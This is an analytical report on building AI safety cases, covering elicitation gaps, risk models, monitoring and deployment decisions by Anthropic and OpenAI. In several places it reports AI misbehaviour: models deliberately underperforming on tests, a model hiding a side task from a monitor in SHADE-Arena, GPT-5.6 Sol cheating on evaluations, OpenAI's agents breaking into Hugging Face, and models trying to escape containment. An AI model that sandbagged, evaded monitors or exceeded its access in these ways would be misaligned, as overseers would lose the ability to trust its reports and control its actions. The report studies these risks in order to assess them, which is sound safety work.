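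They acknowledge that when the risk limit is fixed, a company has an incentive to skew the estimates instead. In the attack model, assuming 40 attempted attacks a year instead of 100 raises the threshold from 8 hours to 16, and few outsiders could prove that 40 is wrong. They suggest, among other things, giving each part of the estimate to a different assessor. For a biological attack, separate people would judge how much AI helps with having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final threshold towards the answer the company wants.

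## Where the engineering tests do not carry over

Sensitivity analysis and back-calculation work well for pumps and flood walls because engineers have records of how often pumps break, they can measure water in metres, and a reactor doesn't behave differently during an inspection. AI developers start with much less knowledge of their systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states that classical safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. The paper acknowledges that traditional cases already deal with probabilistic risks, human operators and gradual drift. Engineers also have to assess some systems that they can't test properly, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears.

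### Checking a risk model against data

An engineer who assumes that a pump breaks once a century can check this against records of how often similar pumps have broken. A developer estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has no such records. It can point out that its models have been in use for years without one, but this is weak evidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how weak. If a system has run for time $t_0$ without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

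$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Under the formula, three years without a catastrophe would give an even chance of another three. To show that the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is no more than one in ten million, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a developer would need about ten million catastrophe-free years. An assessor with good reasons to expect safety can start from a lower estimate of the risk, but those reasons need evidence of their own. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, while AI models and their users keep changing.

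Developers often argue that a model is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues point out that many of these human or automated baselines were never formally certified, so a model that is no worse may still be unsafe.

Parts of a risk model can still be checked. In the ransomware example, analysts could check the estimated harm without AI against crime records, even if they had no data on how much harm a better AI model would add. They can also use an unchecked risk model to see which inputs matter most, as long as they don't treat its total as a measurement. Nuclear regulators are similarly cautious despite having better data. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004), the proceedings of a workshop on radioactive waste, no nuclear power plant had ever received a licence based on a probabilistic assessment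 alone.

### Ranges and scales

To vary an input sensibly, an analyst has to know its plausible range. For capability, tests give only the lower end of that range, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's capabilities optimally.

The distance between a score and a threshold may also be an unreliable safety margin, because models can learn from material they encounter while working (in-context learning). A model that barely fails every part of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks while doing it. Time horizons have a clearer unit than most benchmark scores, but Fithian's analysis showed that equal multiples of them aren't equally hard to gain. A fourfold margin may therefore not be equally hard for a weak model and a strong one to close.

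Participants in the waste workshop recommended asking experts only about measurable quantities. They also recommended asking for an expected value and a range instead of the value the assessment should use, because experts may be biased if they know what the figure is for. Following this advice, a developer could ask experts what time horizon its model would reach within a year with 50 million tokens and the best public scaffold. Someone could later check their answers by running that test, which isn't possible with a question like "How capable could this model become?"

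The answers would still miss techniques nobody has thought of. Back-calculation is less affected by this because it doesn't require an upper end to the range.

### Inputs that change together

Changing one input at a time gives the right answer only if the other inputs would have stayed the same. In an AI safety case they may not, because a developer that has underestimated its model's capability may also have underestimated what elicitation adds and overestimated its safeguards.

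The evidence is mixed on whether newer models are easier to elicit. AISI found that newer models gained more from large token budgets on most benchmarks. Newer models seem to gain less from scaffolds, although those comparisons differed from one another. Barnett and Thiergart think future models may become easier to elicit because they will depend less on scaffolding, but call this very uncertain.

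They have a stronger argument about attackers. A government with skilled hackers has little reason to spend months getting the most out of a model that is worse than its own staff. If the model offers something new, or makes attacks much cheaper, the same government may invest heavily in elicitation. A developer that assumed modest effort because its model seemed weak would then have underestimated both the model and the effort.

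Safeguards may also weaken as capability grows. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model with superhuman skills in relevant areas could subvert the security around it. Human attackers also benefit from a more capable model. In the earlier example, the novice needed fewer requests, which turned a 2.4-fold increase in risk into a fourfold one. These are arguments and invented examples, not measurements, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

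The simple attack model can show how much such links could matter. Let $c$ be the capability the testers found, in doublings of the time horizon, $g(c)$ the further doublings that attackers gain from elicitation, and $u(c)$ the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. With $A$ attempts a year, the expected number of successes is

$$N(c) = A\,u(c)\,p\big(c+g(c)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds. If $p$ follows the same logistic curve as before, with slope $k$, the proportional effect of an error in $c$ is

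$$\frac{d\ln N}{dc} = k(1-p)\big(1+g'(c)\big) + \frac{u'(c)}{u(c)}.$$

An analyst who varies capability alone gets only $k(1-p)$, because holding the other inputs fixed sets $g'$ and $u'$ to zero. The table shows the effect of underestimating capability by one doubling, starting from the earlier figures of 100 attempts, 90% blocked, a slope of 1 and 0.067 successes a year. The sizes of the linked changes are invented.

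| What changes | Successes a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Capability alone | 0.18 | 2.7 times |
| Capability, plus half a doubling more from elicitation | 0.29 | 4.4 times |
| Capability, plus safeguards that block 80% | 0.36 | 5.4 times |
| All three | 0.59 | 8.8 times |

A better model could also gain less from elicitation. If it gained half a doubling less and the safeguards held, the increase would be 1.6 times, and the figure of 2.7 from varying one assumption at a time would be too high. But weaker safeguards would push the result back up, and a cautious developer shouldn't count on the errors cancelling out.

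Confidence in a test result can fall in the same way. In the earlier table of failed tests, doubling the initial chance that a model is dangerous, from 30% to 60%, raised the remaining chance from 4% to 13%. Lowering the share of dangerous models the test catches from 90% to 50% raised it from 4% to 18%. Both changes together raised it to 43%.

A single event can change several inputs at once. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers' advantages, such as access to a model without safety training, last only while the model's weights are secure. Thieves who copied the weights could remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model. In the attack model, losing the safeguards multiplies successes by ten, and an invented gain of two doublings from fine-tuning multiplies them by about seven. A theft would do both, raising successes from 0.067 to 4.7 a year, a factor of about 71. An analyst who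 tried each change separately would report a tenfold increase as the worst result.

Several layers of safeguards don't remove the problem, because they may fail on the same requests. Littlewood and Strigini describe this in software that runs two versions of a program, written by different teams, in the hope that one will catch the other's errors. Experiments had shown less benefit than independent failures would give. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so both versions tend to fail on them. If $\theta$ is the chance that a version fails on a given input, and the versions were developed separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

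$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss 5% of ordinary harmful requests and 55% of cleverly disguised ones, and a tenth of harmful requests are disguised. Each layer misses 10% overall. If their failures were independent, 1% of harmful requests would get past both, but the true figure is about 3.3%.

When inputs depend on each other, engineers usually choose different ones. Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshop gave the example of a radioactive substance's solubility, which depends on the chemistry of its surroundings. They recommended making the chemistry an input and calculating solubility from it, so that the remaining inputs are as independent as possible. The formula for $N(c)$ does the same for AI by making the elicitation gain and the safeguards depend on capability.

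A developer would still have to estimate those relationships. It could repeat the same elicitation experiments and attacks on its safeguards across several generations of models, though a handful of related models would give only a rough trend. The waste programmes had no finished method either, and participants knew of no national programme with a dedicated process for asking experts about correlations.

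### Systems that change after the assessment

Once engineers have validated a conventional system against fixed requirements, its safety justification largely holds until the design changes. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model may not have that stability because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier can update the model without notice. A developer can keep the same weights in service for its own model, but it can't stop outsiders from improving their scaffolds and jailbreaks.

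Ordinary software has a milder form of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one might be. Only a long period of failure-free operation after the fix can restore confidence. A developer that retrains a model to remove one dangerous behaviour faces the same difficulty.

It may argue instead that its development process has worked before. If a process has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

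$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

By Laplace's rule of succession, after nine safe releases the probability that the next one will be safe is 10 in 11, or 91%. Even this modest figure assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and there may be no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. The assumption is harder to defend for AI, because developers usually release a new model when it can do things the last one couldn't.

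The calculations remain useful when the system changes. A developer that has worked out the largest elicitation gap its safety case can tolerate knows how much capability a new scaffold would have to add before that case failed.

### Finding the cliff edges

Engineers know to look for trouble at the top of a flood wall. They can also build a structure to withstand more than it will face and infer that it will cope with normal conditions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this depends on a stress factor that engineers can identify and on behaviour that changes continuously with it. Software usually has neither. A program can handle heavy traffic for years and then crash on 29 February, because it fails under particular combinations of circumstances rather than at high levels of stress.

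For AI models, the token budget is a little like a stress factor, since average scores rise fairly smoothly with it. Scores on individual tasks rise less smoothly, and in EdgeBench they sometimes jumped suddenly.

Developers hope that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before a dangerous one and warn them of a nearby cliff edge. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The dangerous ability might follow too quickly for the next round of tests to catch the precursor first, or one improvement might produce both abilities at once. With time horizons doubling every 4.7 months, a gap of half a doubling would last about ten weeks, so a developer that tested every three months could miss the precursor until the dangerous ability had also appeared.

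Testing at several values is still worthwhile, especially on both sides of the point where the developer expects its case to fail. But such tests can find cliff edges only along the dimensions that the testers vary, and a new jailbreak or an unfamiliar prompt may not lie on any of them.

### Models that recognise a test

Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model, unlike a steel beam in a load test, might recognise a hacking test and deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning may reveal abilities for which people can provide training data, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that it can't systematically reveal abilities that no human has, because testers would have no examples to train the model on.

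If a model's measured capability stays flat as elicitation effort increases, the model might have reached its limit, or it might be underperforming at every level of effort. Varying the effort is therefore not a reliable way to find the limit.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss a technique from the design of fault-tolerant computers that can partly deal with this. The analyst states an assumption $A$ explicitly, estimates how likely it is to hold, and supposes that the system fails whenever it doesn't. In an inability argument, $A$ could be that the model isn't deliberately underperforming. The chance that the inability claim is wrong is then at most

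$$P(\text{wrong}\mid A)\,P(A) + \big(1-P(A)\big).$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability in a cooperative model, and the developer is 95% sure that the model cooperated. The upper bound on the chance of a missed dangerous capability is then 6.9%. Perfect tests would lower it only to 5%, so the developer should work on the evidence for cooperation first. Using this bound, the developer could reach the 99.99% confidence derived earlier from Buhl and colleagues' risk limit only if it were at least 99.99% sure that the model cooperated, and the technique can't provide that assurance.

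### Waste that outlasts the evidence

Radioactive waste repositories have to protect people for up to a million years, far longer than any experiment can run. Participants in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshop found several uncertainties especially hard to express as probabilities, including which model of the future climate is right and how people's behaviour will change. They were also certain that no safety case is exhaustive.

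Finland's regulator handles this by requiring different evidence as the future becomes less predictable. For the first several thousand years, operators calculate the dose to people living nearby, with a limit of 0.1 millisieverts a year for members of a self-sufficient community. After that, the climate may change so much that dose calculations would be largely meaningless, so the regulator limits the rate at which radioactive material escapes from the rock. Beyond a couple of hundred thousand years, it requires no quantitative assessment, and operators use comparisons with nature and bounding analyses, which estimate a limit the true value shouldn't exceed. By then, the spent fuel is potentially less toxic than the natural uranium it came from, and the hazard is comparable to that of a uranium ore deposit.

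AI developers would struggle to copy that last step. Waste becomes less dangerous over time while predictions about it become less reliable, whereas outsiders keep finding ways to elicit more capability from a released model. AI also has no natural benchmark like the ore deposit. A developer can compare its model with models that are already public, but the danger from those is also uncertain and may be growing.

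What-if scenarios are easier to borrow, because analysts can explore what would happen if something went wrong without having to invent a probability for it. An AI developer could ask what would follow if someone stole the weights or published a universal jailbreak, or if the model had underperformed in every test. Somebody still has to decide which scenarios the system must withstand.

A developer can also make a bounding case by bounding the harm instead of the capability. In the attack model, the developer can assume that every attempt that gets past the safeguards succeeds. With 100 attempts and a limit of 0.5 successes a year, the safeguards would have to block 99.5% of attempts. The conclusion then depends on the number of attempts and on whether the safeguards would hold against attackers with such a capable model, but not on elicitation tests.

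The workshop also identified mistakes that AI developers could repeat. An assumption that is cautious about one process may not be cautious about another. For example, testing a model without its refusals is cautious about refusals but may understate its other capabilities. When Taylor and colleagues removed refusals from a finished model, most of its other scores fell. Analysts can also drop a scenario from the analysis by splitting it into smaller ones, each unlikely enough to leave out. A developer that divided cyber misuse into 50 narrow risk models could make the same mistake without noticing.

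Engineers disagree about whether a low probability can make up for a severe outcome. Finland's rules multiply the two, so they could in theory allow a well that has at most a 1% chance of existing in a given year to expose its users to about 10 millisieverts. In Germany, official advisory committees objected to offsetting a high dose with a low probability, and considered possible exposures above 1 millisievert a problem however unlikely. A developer that works backward to a tolerable chance of having missed a catastrophic capability follows the Finnish approach, which some safety engineers would reject.

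### Software that is too reliable to test

The closest precedent for AI may be software in aircraft and nuclear plants. Civil aviation requires critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an assessor with no other evidence would need to see a system run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to give it even odds of running another billion without failure.

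Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 20 years after first submitting their earlier paper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the results could be trusted. AI testers have had a similar experience. AISI can allow 50 million tokens per attempt, but extra tokens wouldn't settle how METR should count the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

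Aviation regulators dropped the numerical requirement for software errors and asked for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini considered this inadequate, because following good practice doesn't show that the failure rate is low enough. British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate systems.

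AI regulators could set a similar cap. If they never accepted more than 90% confidence from capability tests, the safeguards in the earlier back-calculation would have to make the catastrophe 1,000 times rarer. The developer would then have no incentive to claim implausible precision for its tests. The safeguards would have to work independently of the model's capability, which may be difficult because a monitor for a general-purpose model has to recognise harm in almost any subject, whereas a reactor's shutdown system has one narrow task.

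When there is not enough evidence, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options: deploy with limited confidence, don't deploy, or accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Requirements have sometimes become stricter even though the ways of checking them had not improved. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to have a failure probability 100 times lower than the one required at Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

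### What safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems*, start from the principle that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI. They think testing alone can't make up for this when very high confidence is required. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they therefore object to a shift in attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and think it should go the other way.

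This is persuasive when the AI is one part of a larger machine. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that millions of people use for purposes the developer didn't choose. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) begins with the question of what the system is, and for such a chatbot there may be no single answer.

Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, but think that hazard analysis, risk reduction and assurance throughout a system's life would carry over. They would have developers first try to remove a hazard, then make it less likely or less severe, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer might first remove dangerous material from the training data, then train the model to refuse, and then add protection against requests that still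 get through. Removing the material would strengthen an inability argument, because testers would have a reason to expect the model to fail besides having seen it fail in tests.

But the qualitative methods still need some numbers. Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. To apply it, the company needs at least a rough idea of how large the risk is. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of an existential catastrophe could look infinite, in which case no precaution would seem too expensive.

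Barnett and Thiergart, approaching the question from the AI side, reach a conclusion close to Bloomfield and Rushby's, that developers shouldn't rely on capability tests as their main assurance of safety. If they are right that tests can't set upper bounds on capability, back-calculation can do little more than reject inability arguments. They allow an exception for misuse by attackers whom the testers can outdo, which covers a large share of the safety cases developers have tried to make but doesn't cover a model acting on its own.

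Greenblatt, who also worked on the password-locked models, doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long criticised cases written merely to approve a decision, and that a proper case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his complaint about method but leaves open whether companies will produce high-assurance cases. If they don't, sensitivity analysis would still be useful for estimating how much risk they are taking, even when nobody expects that risk to be acceptable.

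Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into those that lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. Bounding what a model could do if it were hiding its abilities is a problem that lacks a scientific consensus. But developers don't need a scientific breakthrough to state a tolerable probability of harm, or the elicitation error at which a case would fail. They could publish both now, along with the assumptions behind them.

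## Margins, re-testing and outside review in deployment decisions

Companies have to decide what to do with a model long before anyone can say exactly how capable it is. They leave a margin below the capability level they consider dangerous, test again as conditions change, and let outsiders look for mistakes. Sometimes they also apply stricter safeguards before they know whether a model needs them. These precautions can limit the damage if a company has misjudged the elicitation gap, but they don't measure the gap.

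### Anthropic's warning lines

In 2024, Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models against "yellow lines", test results meant to warn the company that a model was approaching a dangerous level, or "red line". Staff described two layers of margin. Staying below yellow was supposed to be enough to rule out red, and the red lines themselves left a buffer of about six times the effective compute before a model became dangerous in practice. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation.)

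The teams also informally estimated the chance of crossing a yellow line after three more months of elicitation work, with no further pre-training. They put it at about 30% for autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyber. The chance of crossing at least one line was therefore between 30% and 65%, and about 53% if the three were independent. It was probably below 53%, because better elicitation often helps in several areas at once.

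A reader asked publicly what percentage would make Anthropic treat a line as already crossed. One contributor to the estimates replied that such a rule would be redundant, because the yellow lines already included a margin and Anthropic would repeat the tests early if it found a much better technique. Linking a pause to the estimates could also distort them. The contributor warned against reading too much into the 30%, which partly reflected uncertainty about where Anthropic would draw the next set of lines.

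This is a reasonable defence if the margin is large enough. But under the schedule in Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company tested a new model once it reached four times the compute of the last one tested. If a model only just stayed below a line, compute could grow fourfold before the next test. That would leave a factor of 1.5 from the sixfold buffer, plus any distance between yellow and red. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Anthropic had presumably used some of them in its tests already, but one new technique of that size could have used up the rest of the buffer.

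Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview. The policy itself lists capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. An overall judgement avoids treating a score of 49 as safe and 51 as dangerous, but it gives outsiders no fixed margin to check.

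A margin also requires a test that the model can still fail, because once a model gets nearly everything right, its score can't show whether it is just past a threshold or far beyond it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered capability gains. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction.

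The company also reworded two thresholds, The Next Web reports. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording may be easier to apply, but it also looks harder to meet, because a model could help an expert a great deal without replacing one. If so, the change increased the apparent margin.

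### When to test again

Under its 2024 schedule, Anthropic also re-tested its most capable model every three months, even if it had trained no larger model, to account for improvements in fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on these models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The six-month review is a weaker duty than re-testing, since a company could reread its old results, find nothing wrong and leave the report unchanged.

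The interval between reviews affects how much margin a company needs. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as in the earlier back-calculation, they grow 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. A safety case that covers a model's successors would need at least a 2.4-fold margin to last until a six-monthly review. For a single released model, only better elicitation can use up the margin.

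Some events should prompt a new assessment regardless of the schedule. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects its previous risk report. But the company first has to notice the increase in capability, which is hard with saturated tests. The August report discussed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-deployment tests. A company that schedules its testing around releases may know less about its newest model than about the ones it already sells.

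In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic also promised to re-evaluate the thresholds themselves whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can act as if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level. Wrongly treating a model as Critical therefore slows its development as well as its deployment.

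OpenAI had already taken this approach at the lower level. In December 2025, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

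OpenAI had received the test results only a few days earlier and was still benchmarking Astra, but it tightened security around the model, began monitoring all of its uses as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Some of the development that the Critical safeguards are supposed to cover had already happened, because a model can't be tested until it exists.

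OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company gathered over the next three and a half weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it escaped from a hardened browser's sandbox and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

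On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover browser software and an operating system, so the company had to use some judgement and chose the cautious reading.

Astra's success on these tests made OpenAI's decision much easier. If the model had failed, OpenAI would have had to decide how many failures were enough to lift the restrictions. Its August announcement gave no probability below which it would consider the capability ruled out. Without such a threshold, a precaution could last indefinitely or end whenever commercial pressure became strong enough.

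### What a false alarm costs

If Astra had turned out to lack the capability, OpenAI would have lost time and computing power for little immediate benefit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. But only part of that loss is due to the Astra decision, because the pause also followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

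OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it monitors. The company requires such monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision of 7 August extended it to everything else Astra did with tools, so only that extension counts towards the cost of a false alarm. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety research.

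The precautions also burden users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT may prompt a user to review a flagged action, while a flagged task running through the API stops. OpenAI also restricted advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, so most defenders had to wait for a tool that could have helped them. If the model had not been dangerous, these restrictions would not have protected anyone from it, although the new security controls would still have been useful for later models.

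A simple calculation shows when such a precaution is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, $C$ the cost of the precaution and $L$ the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without it. If the precaution prevents all of that harm, it is worthwhile on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a precaution costs $200 million and a dangerous model would cause an expected $10 billion of harm (both figures are invented), the precaution breaks even when the probability that the model is dangerous is 2%. If a negative test result has left a 4% chance of danger, as in an earlier example, the developer should keep the precaution, even though it would turn out to be unnecessary about 24 times in 25.

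The company bears most of $C$, while other people would suffer most of $L$. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore demand too much evidence of danger before it acts. Competition makes this worse. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

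Anthropic chose a less demanding precaution for another capability, autonomous AI research. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to be close to its threshold for this capability, so it promised to write sabotage risk reports for future frontier models. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. The 53-page report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, rated the overall risk of catastrophe as very low. Writing a report is far less demanding than pausing development, but it improves safety only if the company would act on bad findings.

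### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found very little evidence that put an upper bound on what the model could do autonomously.

The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. The question at least allowed for some further elicitation. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Three had initially called it likely and two had considered it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

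METR thought that Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated the result, and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five. The five may instead have misunderstood the question. But if Anthropic followed up on just the positive answers, the procedure could only lower the count.

METR also wanted more testable predictions, such as which long tasks the model would fail. It objected that Anthropic had not used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to test how well the model could hide its reasoning. In another test, SHADE-Arena, the model tried to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic treated the model's score with a hidden scratchpad as an approximate upper bound, but METR expected further training to raise that score.

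Anthropic then told METR privately that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less concerned about that skill but slightly more suspicious that other experiments in the report had unnoticed problems.

METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence for a review in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. A company that relied on such evidence would have to release each model before knowing whether it was safe to do so.

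The reviewers recommended more rigorous ways of ruling out dangerous capabilities, and believed that tests could still set upper bounds for current models. They also examined which claims had to stay true for the report's conclusions to apply to later models. They wanted Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. A company can use such a list to decide when to reassess, even if its own model hasn't changed.

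The review led to some improvements. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and after Anthropic revised its report, the reviewers dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Readers can't check all the reviewers' reasons because some of the information was private. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but METR reports that the company's publication check changed the wording of one minor point and affected no major conclusion. METR wants future developers to have the right to redact sensitive information but no general veto.

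In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Most of the relevant tests had saturated, so the assessment again relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Their findings covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

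Other outsiders have only the published results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. It also says the companies under-elicit their models and share too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

Reviewers could avoid some of these problems by testing the model themselves. METR pointed out in its 2024 guidelines that a developer could modify a model so that it fails particular test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability. Evaluators who try to elicit that ability make such cheating harder, while reviewers who only read the developer's report would probably miss it.

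### OpenAI's safety reviews and proposed limits

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

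By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the process doesn't replace outside review.

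These reviews rely less on a model's inability and more on containment. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. Elicitation matters here for a different reason, which is that containment will look stronger than it is if testers under-elicit the models trying to escape.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds for the industry, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each one. The first threshold would concentrate on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. As Anews reports, OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its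 perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct next token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Perplexity doesn't depend on the quality of the testers' scaffold, which makes it convenient as a common standard but also means it leaves out much of what elicitation adds. For example, the larger token budget that lengthened time horizons in AISI's cyber tests would not have changed the models' perplexity on a fixed text.

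According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity can't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The other evaluations could fill some of the gaps, but deciding how hard to elicit the model would again be difficult.

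### Testing the people who decide

Even a good safety case can't help an executive who doesn't understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that time pressure and AI-written documents make this lack of understanding more likely, because a company can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody there fully understands.

The paper proposes that decision-makers write a statement claiming that they understand enough to make the decision, and support it with evidence. The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and how the company has framed it. Decision-makers have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

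In a prediction test for an inability argument, an executive could be asked what would happen if the model's true time horizon were five times the measured one. In the earlier back-calculation, the safety case held only for errors up to fourfold, so an executive who understood the case would answer that the argument fails. A harder question could combine a smaller elicitation error with a threshold that was set too high.

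The researchers devised similar tests for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They have not yet given the tests to anyone, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who has rehearsed the answers.
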